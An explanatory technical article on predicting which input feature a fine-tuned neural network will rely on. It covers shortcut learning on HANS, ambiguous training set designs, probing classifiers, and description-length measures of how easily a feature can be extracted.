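# Predicting Which Feature a Fine-Tuned Model Will Rely On: Probes, Description Length and Extractability

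## What is being predicted, and why do the training data not settle it?

Developers usually train a large neural network in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from a large, general body of data, for instance by filling in missing words in ordinary text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples for one task, each labeled with the correct answer. These examples often don't determine which property of the input the network will use to reach those answers, and this matters when the network is given inputs unlike its training examples. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that if most training pictures of cows show grassland, a network can score well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. The research described here tries to predict before fine-tuning which property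 a network will use, mainly by measuring how easily a simple classifier can detect each property from the pretrained network's internal state.

### Representations, features and probes

Many of the early experiments used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Google pretrained it on 3.3 billion words of English to guess masked words and whether one sentence follows another. When BERT processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every word or word fragment. These vectors are the model's internal representations. BERT-base, the smaller version, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. To fine-tune BERT for a classification task, a researcher adds a small classifier that turns the vectors into a label, then trains the classifier and BERT together on labelled examples, so BERT's own weights change too.

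A feature is a property that an input either has or lacks, such as containing the word "not", showing a red object, or having a subject that agrees with its verb. To find out whether a model's representations carry a feature, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts a property from another model's representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). They normally freeze the model and train only the probe. Otherwise, training could change the model's representations to suit the probe's task, and the result would no longer describe what pretraining had produced (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*).

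Probes have recovered a great deal of grammar from BERT. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, tested eight kinds of linguistic information, including semantic roles (who did what to whom). In "Mary pushed John", Mary is the pusher and John the one pushed. Their probe received the vectors for a verb and for one phrase belonging to it, and had to name the phrase's role. It received no vectors from the rest of the sentence, so any information about the wider context had to come through BERT. The probe scored 91.3 on BERT-base, compared with 75.4 when it had only BERT's context-free word vectors. These are F1 scores, which run to 100 and penalise both wrong labels and missed ones. The 91.3 result is the source of the often repeated claim that semantic roles can be recovered from BERT at over 90%. It applies to a fairly easy version of the task, since the probe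 did not have to find the phrases itself.

### The word-overlap case

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies or contradicts another, the hypothesis. "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him", so this pair has the label "entailment". "You outwitted me" and "You have never outwitted me" have the label "contradiction", and pairs where neither relation holds are "neutral". The usual training set, MultiNLI, contains 392,702 such pairs.

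McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were getting some of these pairs right with a crude rule, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. They generated a test set, HANS, in which this rule gives the right answer for half the pairs. For example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", but "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", although the words are the same.

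After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT scored 84% on the ordinary test set. On the HANS pairs built around word overlap, it scored 95% where "entailment" was correct and 16% where it was not. On pairs that swap subject and object, it scored 0%. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this type, in which the fine-tuned model predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer". People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but crowd workers scored 75% where entailment was correct and 77% where it was not, so their mistakes did not come from treating word overlap as entailment. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, found a similar gap for BERT-base with ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on the overlap pairs that are not entailed.

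A probe can recover who followed whom from pretrained BERT, yet a classifier built on the same BERT answers as if that information were missing. Fine-tuning might have erased it, but McCoy and colleagues think this unlikely because MultiNLI is tiny compared with the pretraining corpus. BERT is also able to learn the task. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, an increase of about 8%, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS.

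To check whether some of that improvement came from memorised templates, they left certain sentence types out of the added data. BERT still got every subject–object swap right when the added data contained none. But when the added data included only passives that are not entailed, BERT got all the entailed ones wrong (for example, "The authors were supported by the tourists", therefore "The tourists supported the authors"). The added data had taught it something about roles, but apparently also a new shortcut about passives.

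### What the training data left open

In the MultiNLI data used to train BERT, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs with full overlap that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so about 89% of such pairs have the label "entailment". Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, made their own count of nearly the same data and got 2,139 against 241, or 90%.

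Even the contradicting pairs are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks (premise "I don't care", hypothesis "I care"). A model can get these right by also learning that dropping a negation means contradiction, and still apply the overlap rule to all other pairs.

A model that answered "entailment" on every full-overlap pair, and made no other mistakes, would be wrong on 261 of 392,702 pairs, or about 0.07%. The data did favour the correct rule, since only that rule fits every pair, but so few errors would have had little effect on training. The outcome is worse when the data contain no counterexamples. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned a larger model, Llama-2-7B, on data in which every entailed pair had full overlap and no other pair did, and its accuracy on full-overlap pairs that are not entailed fell towards zero.

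In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on shape, on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or on position would therefore classify every training picture correctly. People use shape, but the network used position, and its performance dropped to random guessing when the experimenters moved the objects around. An ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training set, could not have revealed this because all three rules would also classify its pictures correctly.

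The same uncertainty appears between copies of one model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, varying only the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test pairs, but their scores on subject–object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Because every copy was trained on the same examples, the content of the training set cannot explain these differences.

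Something besides the data must therefore determine which feature the model relies on. Machine learning researchers call a learner's built-in preferences its inductive bias, and much of a fine-tuned model's inductive bias presumably comes from pretraining. Lovering and colleagues turned this idea into a testable hypothesis. They distinguish a target feature, which determines the correct label by definition (here, whether the premise implies the hypothesis), from a spurious feature, which only correlates with the label in training (here, word overlap). They predict that which feature a fine-tuned model relies on depends on how reliably each one predicts the label in the fine-tuning data and on its extractability, meaning how easily it can be recovered from the pretrained model's representations.

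If the hypothesis is right, BERT followed the overlap rule because matching words are so much easier to extract than grammatical roles that 261 counterexamples were too few to compensate. The experiment with 30,000 added pairs fits the hypothesis's claim about reliability but does not test extractability, which Lovering and colleagues later measured for 20 pairs of features in grammar tasks. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), a study of why models fail to carry facts from one language to another, uses the same two factors, which it calls informativeness and extractability, to explain how strongly a model encodes the language of a text.

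### Represented, easy to read out, used

Part of the puzzle is that saying a model "knows" a feature can mean that its representations contain the feature, that a simple classifier can easily read the feature out of them, or that the model's outputs depend on the feature.

It takes little for a representation to contain a feature. The words of a sentence and their order determine who followed whom, so a powerful enough classifier could work out the roles from the text alone, and its success would be little evidence about BERT. A probe's failure is not conclusive either, because the feature may be present in a form that that probe cannot detect.

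Some features are easier for a probe to read out than others. Lovering and colleagues compare two features, whether the word "dog" occurs in a sentence and whether "dog" is the subject of the verb "run". A probe may end up detecting both with high accuracy, but the first is easier to detect. A final score like the 91.3 for semantic roles doesn't show this difference. The probing study also had no score for word overlap, so nobody could tell from it whether semantic roles or word overlap was easier to read out, and the puzzle depends on that comparison.

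A probe does not show whether a model uses a feature, which is a question about the model's behaviour. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of the method. Researchers train the model on one task and the probe on another, so the probe's score does not measure how the model does its original task. Tenney, Das and Pavlick warn of their own results that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used."

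*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) compares models that recognise an author's style. Probes read features such as word length and punctuation density equally well from all the models, at the same layers. Yet performance on the authorship task differed fourfold between two models that had the same pretrained backbone but different methods of scoring a match. The more plausible explanation, according to the paper, is that the models use the features differently.

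*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) gives the most direct recent evidence that these claims are not equivalent and that the middle one has predictive value. Mehri and Schütze took facts that language models already encode, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned the model on some places, such as Paris, without revealing the scheme, and tested it on others, such as Munich. The model can answer "crab" for Munich only by building on what it already encodes about continents.

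They repeated this for 70 relations and eleven models. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well each model could recall the original facts and how well a linear probe (one that only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation) could read them out. Within each model, the probe's accuracy correlated with success on the new places at between 0.87 and 0.92. The correlation was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after they controlled for recall, how often the names occur in pretraining text, and the size of the relation. A model could recall a fact reliably and still fail to use it after fine-tuning. When a fine-tuned model gave a place the wrong animal, the continent associated with that animal was more often among the probe's top guesses for the place than among the pretrained model's own. The design has no second feature that also predicts the labels, so it shows when a model will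 use a feature but not which of two it would use.

### What counts as a forecast

A shortcut is much easier to explain after it is discovered than to predict. A prediction must be made before fine-tuning, using only the pretrained model and the training data. Probing the fine-tuned model is not a substitute, because fine-tuning can change the representations that the probe reads.

The prediction also has to name the feature. "The model will take a shortcut" is too vague to be proved wrong. In the star-and-moon pictures, it would count as correct whether the model relied on position or pixel count. So a forecaster can only rank features that somebody has thought of.

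The check also has to use conflict examples, which are inputs where the candidate features point to different answers, such as the subject–object swaps. Ordinary test accuracy won't work, because it was nearly identical for 100 copies of BERT that handled the swaps very differently. A forecast based only on the pretrained model and the data would be the same for all 100 copies despite these differences, so at best it can be right about the typical one.

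By these standards, the original HANS study already contained a forecast. McCoy and colleagues expected shortcuts because of the lopsided counts in MultiNLI and the design of the models. Based on the designs, they predicted that a model that ignores word order would adopt the overlap rule, a model that reads words in sequence would treat any unbroken stretch of the premise as entailed, and a model that works on parse trees would do the same with any complete phrase or clause. They then tested these predictions on conflict examples. Every model did far worse than chance where the rules give the wrong answer, which confirmed the general expectation. The predicted matches between rules and designs mostly did not hold, because every model failed on all three kinds of example. McCoy and colleagues used each model's architecture to argue which features should be easy for it, but they did not measure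 how easy any of those features was for that model.

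## How do you build a training set that cannot tell two features apart?

MultiNLI is a poor place to test whether extractability decides which feature a model uses, because nobody controlled how often word overlap and entailment occur together in it, and its sentence pairs differ in many other ways. Lovering and colleagues therefore generated training sets in which a target feature and a spurious feature predict the label equally well. If a model fine-tuned on such a set still prefers one feature, the preference can't come from how reliably each feature predicts the label.

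### Four groups of inputs

The designer picks a target feature and a spurious feature, which divide all possible inputs into four groups: "both", "neither", "s-only" (the spurious feature without the target) and "t-only" (the target without the spurious feature). The training set contains equal numbers of "both" examples, labeled 1, and "neither" examples, labeled 0. A classifier that uses only the target feature and one that uses only the spurious feature give the same answer on every training example. They disagree on every s-only and t-only example, so the designer keeps those for the test.

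One task Lovering and colleagues used is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The target feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is that the noun just before the verb is singular. The table has one sentence for each group ("wound" here means "injure"). The first three are theirs, and the t-only sentence follows the same pattern. The last four columns show whether the sentence is acceptable under each of four possible rules.

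| Group | Sentence | Correct answer | Verb agrees | Singular noun before verb | Both features needed | Either feature enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both (training) | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| neither (training) | The piano teachers of the lawyers wounds the handyman. | no | no | no | no | no |
| s-only (test) | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. | no | no | yes (wrong) | no | yes (wrong) |
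| t-only (test) | The piano teachers of the lawyers wound the handyman. | yes | yes | no (wrong) | no (wrong) | yes |

Training fixes the answers for sentences with both features or neither and leaves the other two groups open, so exactly four rules built from these two features fit the training set. Each rule produces a different pattern of errors. A model that relies on the singular noun gets every conflict example wrong. A model that requires both features errs only on t-only sentences, and a model that accepts either feature errs only on s-only sentences. Trained models rarely follow any rule without exception, so the designer uses the error rate in each group to measure the degree of reliance.

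### Adding counterexamples

Testing a model after fully ambiguous training shows which feature it prefers, but not how strongly. To measure this, Lovering and colleagues add s-only examples to the training set and see how many it takes to change the model's behavior. The s-only rate is the share of all training examples that are s-only. For word overlap, MultiNLI's s-only rate is about 0.07%.

The experimenters start with 2,000 sentences, half "both" and half "neither", and prepare versions with s-only rates of 0%, 0.1% (about two counterexamples), 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They fine-tune on each version separately, with three random seeds, and record the threshold, which is the lowest rate at which the model's F-score exceeds 0.99 (1 is perfect). A threshold of 0% means the model uses the target feature even when the training data contains no counterexamples. A threshold of 20% means it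 keeps relying on the spurious feature until a large part of the data contradicts it. The experimenters can then compare each pair's threshold with the extractability of its two features.

The number is coarse because it can take only seven widely spaced values. High s-only rates also change more than the evidence against the spurious feature. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) use the same split in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* to train a model with rewards instead of labeled answers. At an s-only rate of p, they fill the rest of the training set with equal shares of (1 − p)/2 from "both" and "neither", so at a rate of 50% only a quarter of the prompts have the target feature. In one task with a hard-to-read target, the reward on "both" prompts dropped sharply at high rates. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may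 have learned to act as if the target were always absent.

### Other versions of the design

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) train networks from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?" Two grammatical rules fit the training examples, and these play the role of the two features. The hierarchical rule uses the structure of the sentence and moves the main verb's auxiliary ("does") to the front. The linear rule uses only the order of the words and moves whichever auxiliary comes earliest. The rules produce different questions when the subject contains a clause of its own. From "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", the hierarchical rule makes "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" and the linear rule makes "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

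The training set has no questions of this kind. It does include such sentences as plain statements, which the network only has to copy, so the sentence type is not new to it at test time. McCoy, Frank and Linzen scored only the first word of each question because most networks garbled the rest and rarely produced exactly what either rule predicts. The first word is enough to distinguish "do" from "don't", and for most of the networks it was one of these two auxiliaries more than 98% of the time.

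They added two checks that any design of this kind could use. First, they trained the networks on data that supported only the linear rule or only the hierarchical rule. A network that reads words in sequence and a network built around parse trees could each learn either rule for questions perfectly, as judged by the first word, so their preferences on the ambiguous data did not come from an inability to learn the other rule. Second, they added a task in which the networks put sentences into the present tense. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb becomes "swims" if it agrees with its subject and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun. Two of the sequential designs had preferred the hierarchical rule for questions, but all the sequential designs made the verb agree with the nearest noun. A preference on one pair of rules may therefore be weak evidence of a preference for hierarchical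 rules in general.

Artificial images make it easy to separate cues because the designer can set shape, texture and color independently. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, use pictures of a large letter drawn with small copies of a different letter, so shape and texture point to different answers. In another dataset, Trifeature, they can make two cues coincide in every training picture. They then probe the trained network to see which cue is easier to read out. This measures which cue the network represents better, but doesn't directly show which one it uses to answer.

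With large language models, the ambiguous examples can go into the prompt, and no weights need to change. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, give a model 16 labeled examples. For instance, the eight labeled 1 might all be positive reviews of films and the eight labeled 0 negative reviews of restaurants. The labels are bare digits, which give no hint whether the task is about sentiment or topic. The model then labels 1,200 test items on which the two features disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews. If f(x) is the model's answer and h(x) is the answer according to one feature, the score for that feature is

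$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

or simply the share of test items on which the model and the feature agree. The two features give opposite answers on every test item, so their scores always add up to 1.

An ambiguous training set can be a single example. If f(3) = 6, then f(4) could be 6 (a constant), 7 (adding three) or 8 (doubling). Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, trained small networks from scratch on puzzles like this, with numbers written as strings of repeated letters. They trained each network 100 times and counted the share of runs that followed a given rule on every test input. One recurrent network, trained only on a mapping from ten a's to ten b's, never followed either candidate rule ("output as many b's as there are a's" or "always output ten b's") without error.

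### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use many small ambiguous training sets instead of one. They test whether a model that has learned to predict sequences also generalizes in terms of the hidden state that produced them. In one case, they pretrain models on lists of moves from the board game Othello, where the state is the board position that the moves lead to. They then assign 0 or 1 at random to each board position, fine-tune the model on a small number of games labeled accordingly, and have it label other games. They repeat this with new random labels.

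No single answer to an unseen game is correct, because the few labeled games don't determine it. So Vafa and colleagues compare the model's answers on pairs of games. If the model generalizes by board position, two games that lead to the same board should get the same label, whatever the labels were in that round. Games that lead to different boards should often get different labels. With $\hat m_D$ for the model fine-tuned on dataset D and $\phi(x)$ for the board that game x leads to, the two measures are

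$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')]$$

Both are necessary, since a model that always answers 1 gets a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero.

The pretrained Othello models chose a legal move about 90% of the time or more, but they did poorly on this test. Vafa and colleagues guessed that the models were grouping boards by which moves are legal next, since different boards can allow the same moves and pretraining only requires the model to predict the next move. To check, they split the pairs of games with different boards by whether the two boards had the same legal moves. Every model they tested gave more similar answers to pairs with the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned a model to output the board itself, it often produced a wrong board that still had the right legal moves.

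In the four-way split, the board corresponds to the target feature and the set of legal moves to the spurious feature. An ordinary probe could not have determined which of the two the model relies on. The method also works without discrete states. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that predicts planetary orbits almost perfectly, and found that it does not generalize on new tasks according to the masses, relative positions and velocities that govern the orbits.

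### Missing t-only examples

Changing "lawyer" to "lawyers" is enough to make a t-only sentence for the agreement task, but often no change that simple exists. Another of Lovering and colleagues' tasks concerns words like "ever", which need a context such as negation. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is acceptable, and "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not. The spurious feature is that the sentence contains "no" or "not". Every acceptable "ever" sentence that their templates produce contains one of these words, so the target never occurs without the spurious feature.

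For this reason, their tests on English sentences include "both", "neither" and s-only examples but no t-only ones. A model that accepts a sentence only if it has both features would get a perfect score. The threshold therefore measures how much evidence it takes before the model stops treating the spurious feature as sufficient, but the model may still not rely on the target alone.

Lovering and colleagues also ran a version with sequences of ten numbers, where t-only examples are easy to make. The spurious feature was that the number 2 occurs somewhere in the sequence, and one target was that the first and last numbers are the same. For every target, the networks learned to get the "both" group right, but they did not always get the t-only group right. Similarly, Cruz and colleagues found that on most of their tasks, adding s-only prompts to the training set did not reliably improve behavior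 on t-only prompts. They suggest that the model may have learned to handle "both", "neither" and s-only prompts as separate cases, which leaves it without a rule for t-only prompts.

### Blends of two rules

A model may also combine the two features, and Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) designed a test for this in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. They trained a small recurrent network to tell positive from negative film reviews. In the ambiguous training set, reviews of one sentiment always contained the word "film" and reviews of the other never did. The test reviews contained "film" but had the sentiment that never appeared with it in training. The network classified 19.7% of them correctly, so it had mostly relied on the word.

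Dasgupta and colleagues then added reviews to the training set that lacked "film" but had the opposite sentiment, which are s-only examples if the spurious feature is the absence of "film". These should have shown the network that the word's absence doesn't determine sentiment, but accuracy rose only to 30.1%. As a control, they removed all reviews containing "film" from the training set, and accuracy on the same test was 84%. The network could therefore judge reviews containing a word it had never seen, so the novelty of the test reviews doesn't explain its lower accuracy when it had seen "film" with only one sentiment. Dasgupta and colleagues call this exemplar-based generalization, which means judging a new input by its overall resemblance to the training examples, even where one feature would be enough.

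On face images, they also compared training sets with the same correlation between the two features (0.58) but different shares of the four groups. The deficit disappeared when about an eighth of the training images were t-only. The correlation alone is therefore not enough to predict what a model will do with an ambiguous training set, so designers have to report the shares of all four groups.

Blends are harder to detect when an experiment combines the two conflict groups into one score, as Si and colleagues do. A model that requires both features agrees with the target on all s-only items and no t-only items, so it scores 0.5. A model that accepts either feature also scores 0.5, as does random guessing. Separate scores for the two groups would distinguish the blends from each other and from guessing.

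### Conflict examples that are strange in other ways

Conflict examples are by design unlike anything in training, so a model may fail on them for reasons unrelated to the choice of feature, and a high error rate alone doesn't show which feature it relies on. The template sentences in HANS, for example, look quite different from the text in MultiNLI. BERT's failures on HANS are convincing evidence that it relies on the overlap rule because it did well on pairs in the same style where that rule gives the right answer. The statements in the zebra task and the "film" control provide the same kind of check.

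### Different seeds, different rules

The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned on MultiNLI differed widely on subject–object swaps and on the whole category of word-overlap pairs that are not entailed, where accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On ordinary test pairs, two copies agreed on 93.1% of labels on average. McCoy, Min and Linzen think that training can end in many different solutions that fit the data about equally well, and that BERT has no strong bias toward any of them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that sorted the 100 copies into those that used syntax on overlap pairs and those that behaved as if word order didn't matter. The two kinds sit in separate basins, which are regions of weight settings with low training error, separated by settings with higher error.

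Ambiguous training sets produce the same kind of spread. In the question task, one of McCoy, Frank and Linzen's designs followed the hierarchical rule between 17% and 90% of the time, depending only on the random seed. They report medians over 100 runs. Lovering and colleagues used three seeds for each setting. If one run in four behaved differently from the rest, there would be a 42% chance that none of the three runs showed that behavior.

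Averaging over seeds helps to some extent. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of human-like cognitive biases in fine-tuned language models, found moderate variation between three seeds, and the averages correlated strongly with the scores of the original fine-tuned models. But if half the runs follow the target and half follow the spurious feature, their average looks the same as if every run mixed the two. Kharitonov and Chaabouni avoid this problem by counting the runs that follow a rule perfectly, but their count ignores runs that follow it imperfectly.

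### Features nobody listed

The four sentences about piano teachers contain a third feature that predicts the label. The acceptable training sentence has the verb "wound", and the unacceptable one has "wounds". A model could learn to reject any sentence whose verb ends in "s", and it would then get the s-only and t-only sentences right, just as a model that had learned agreement would. Adding sentences with singular subjects, such as "The piano teacher of the lawyer wounds the handyman", removes this shortcut because some acceptable sentences then have verbs ending in "s".

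Designers have to notice such a shortcut before they can remove it. McCoy, Frank and Linzen left out test sentences in which one auxiliary was singular and the other plural, because a network could have picked the right one by matching its number to the subject. A careful designer can hope to find most such shortcuts in a small artificial grammar with 75 words. Vafa and colleagues had a well-defined game, but they discovered the reliance on legal moves only because they thought to test for it.

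Natural text probably has too many predictive features to list completely. Lovering and colleagues assume one target and one spurious feature, but say that in practice there may be many spurious ones. Si and colleagues' "topic" feature is the difference between film reviews from IMDb and reviews from Yelp, which presumably also differ in length, vocabulary and style. A model that preferred "topic" to sentiment could be relying on any of these.

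## How does description length measure the ease of reading out a feature?

To test their hypothesis, Lovering and colleagues used description length to measure how easily a feature can be read out. Description length is the number of bits it takes to send a feature's labels to someone who already has the model's representations. The easier the feature is for a probe to learn, the fewer bits this takes. A probe's final accuracy doesn't measure how easily the probe learned the feature.

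The idea comes from statistics. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed the minimum description length principle for choosing between models of the same data. The principle favors the model that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the bits needed to describe the model itself. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applied the principle to deep networks, and *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) applied it to probes.

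### Good predictions make short messages

Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the representations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of n sentences. Only the sender has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, which are 1 for sentences with the feature and 0 for the rest. If the two have agreed on a classifier p that turns each representation into a probability for each label, the sender can transmit all the labels in

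$$L_p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

bits, plus at most one bit for the whole message. A label to which the classifier gave probability 0.5 costs one bit. At probability 0.99 it costs 0.014 bits, and at 0.01 it costs 6.6 bits. Fractions of a bit make sense because the sender encodes the whole sequence at once.

Good predictions shorten the message because the number of short messages is limited. A code that uses them for some label sequences must use long messages for others. The sender and receiver use the short ones for sequences that the classifier gives a high probability. If the classifier is good, the true sequence is one of these. The formula is also the cross-entropy loss, which classifiers are normally trained to minimize, so training a probe shortens the message.

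The baseline is the uniform code, which ignores the representations and gives each of the K possible labels the same probability:

$$L_{\text{unif}}(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = n \log_2 K$$

When labels are pure coin flips, Blier and Ollivier prove by counting the possible short programs that there is less than a one in a thousand chance that any program that outputs the labels, even one written specially for them, is over 11 bits shorter than the uniform code. Image networks can still reach 100% accuracy on randomly labeled training pictures by memorizing the labels. Memorizing would appear to shorten the description only if the sender left out the bits needed to send the network.

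### Paying for the probe

The first formula leaves out exactly that cost, because it assumes that the receiver already has the classifier. The sender trained the probe on the labels, and the receiver doesn't have those yet. One solution is a two-part code, in which the sender first transmits the probe's weights $\theta^*$ and then the labels:

$$L_{\text{2-part}} = L_{\text{param}}(\theta^*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_{\theta^*}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

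The difficulty is choosing a code for the weights. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* notes that the crudest form of the principle gives no guidance on this. The obvious choice of 32 bits per weight makes the description of a neural network far too long. Blier and Ollivier give the example of CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, whose labels take 166,000 bits in the uniform code. A network with a million weights would take 32 million bits for the weights alone, about 200 times as much.

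Most weights don't need 32 bits of precision, and the variational code takes advantage of this. The sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution α over the weights. Training then produces a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights whose exact value matters and wide for the others. The code length is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}[C(\theta)]$$

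Here C(θ) is the number of bits needed to encode the labels, by the first formula, using a probe with weights θ. The second term is the average of C(θ) over weights drawn from β. The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and it grows as β moves away from the prior. If the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, narrowing it to a standard deviation of 0.01 around the same center takes about 6 bits. A weight that doesn't affect the predictions can keep its prior distribution and add no bits.

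The formula relies on a technique called bits-back. The sender picks exact weights from β using other data that the receiver needs anyway. The receiver recovers that data afterwards, so its length is subtracted from the cost of sending the weights. Training the probe to minimize the whole expression makes the weights more precise only when this shortens the code for the labels by more than it lengthens the code for the weights. The total length is never less than the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the probe family gives the labels, averaged over its prior.

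### Sending the labels in blocks

The online code, also called the prequential code, never transmits any weights. The sender and receiver agree on the probe's architecture, its training procedure and the random seed, and they split the labels into blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. The sender transmits the first block in the uniform code. Both parties now have the same labels, so each can train the same probe on them. The sender uses that probe to encode the second block. Both then train a new probe on the first two blocks, use it for the third, and continue to the end. The total is

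$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} C_j, \qquad C_j = -\sum_{i=t_{j-1}+1}^{t_j} \log_2 p_{(j-1)}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $C_j$ is the cost of block j and $p_{(j-1)}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before it.

Each probe predicts labels it was not trained on, so memorizing earlier labels helps only if it carries over to later ones. Retraining after every label would usually give a shorter code, but the computing time would grow with the square of the number of examples, as *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) points out. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the amount sent so far, so they need only ten rounds of training. The last block is half the data, and the sender encodes it with a probe trained on the other half.

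### An online code by hand

For example, 16 sentences with binary labels can be split into blocks that end at sentences 2, 4, 8 and 16. The uniform code uses 16 bits for the labels. On the blocks after the first, the probes' loss might be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per label for an easy feature, and 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 for a hard one.

| Block | Labels in block | Probe trained on | Easy: bits per label | Easy: cost | Hard: bits per label | Hard: cost |
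|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 | nothing (uniform code) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3–4 | 2 | labels 1–2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5–8 | 4 | labels 1–4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 9–16 | 8 | labels 1–8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Total | 16 | | | 4.6 | | 11.6 |

A total of 4.6 bits means that the sequence of probes gave the true labels a joint probability of about 1 in 24. Under the uniform code, that probability is 1 in 65,536.

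Lovering and colleagues define relative extractability as the description length of the spurious feature divided by that of the target. If the easy feature is the spurious one, the ratio is 4.6 / 11.6 = 0.40, and they hypothesize that the model will need many counterexamples before it stops relying on the spurious feature. If the easy feature is the target, the ratio is 11.6 / 4.6 = 2.5, and the model should need few or none.

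The table also shows why people describe the online code as the area under a learning curve. On a plot of the probe's loss per label against the number of examples it has trained on, each block is a bar whose height is the loss and whose width is the number of labels, and the code length is the total area of the bars. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the sender retrains after every label, the expected code length is exactly the area under the curve of expected loss from 0 to n examples. Accuracy measures only the height of the curve at the right-hand end. Two features can end at the same height with very different areas if the probe learns one after ten examples and the other after ten thousand. The area also depends on n, so comparisons between features can change with the size of the dataset.

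The online code has no separate term for the probe, but Voita and Titov derive one from it. Suppose a probe trained on all 16 labels of the easy feature has a loss of 0.05 bits on each. Someone who already had that probe could receive the labels in 0.8 bits. The remaining 3.8 bits of the online code are needed because the receiver doesn't have the probe in advance.

Blier and Ollivier interpreted this difference as the information that the trained weights contain about the data, but this was only an interpretation because the message encodes only labels. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) supported it with a proof that the expected difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained network's weights if the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. A probe for a hard feature may not fit its labels well enough for the proof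 to apply. They also found that the difference correlates at above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance on two image datasets.

### Real labels against random ones

Voita and Titov tested both codes on a problem that Hewitt and Liang raised in 2019, which is that a probe can score well on labels that have nothing to do with language. Hewitt and Liang demonstrated this with a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same one in every sentence. A probe can get these tags right only by memorizing each word's tag.

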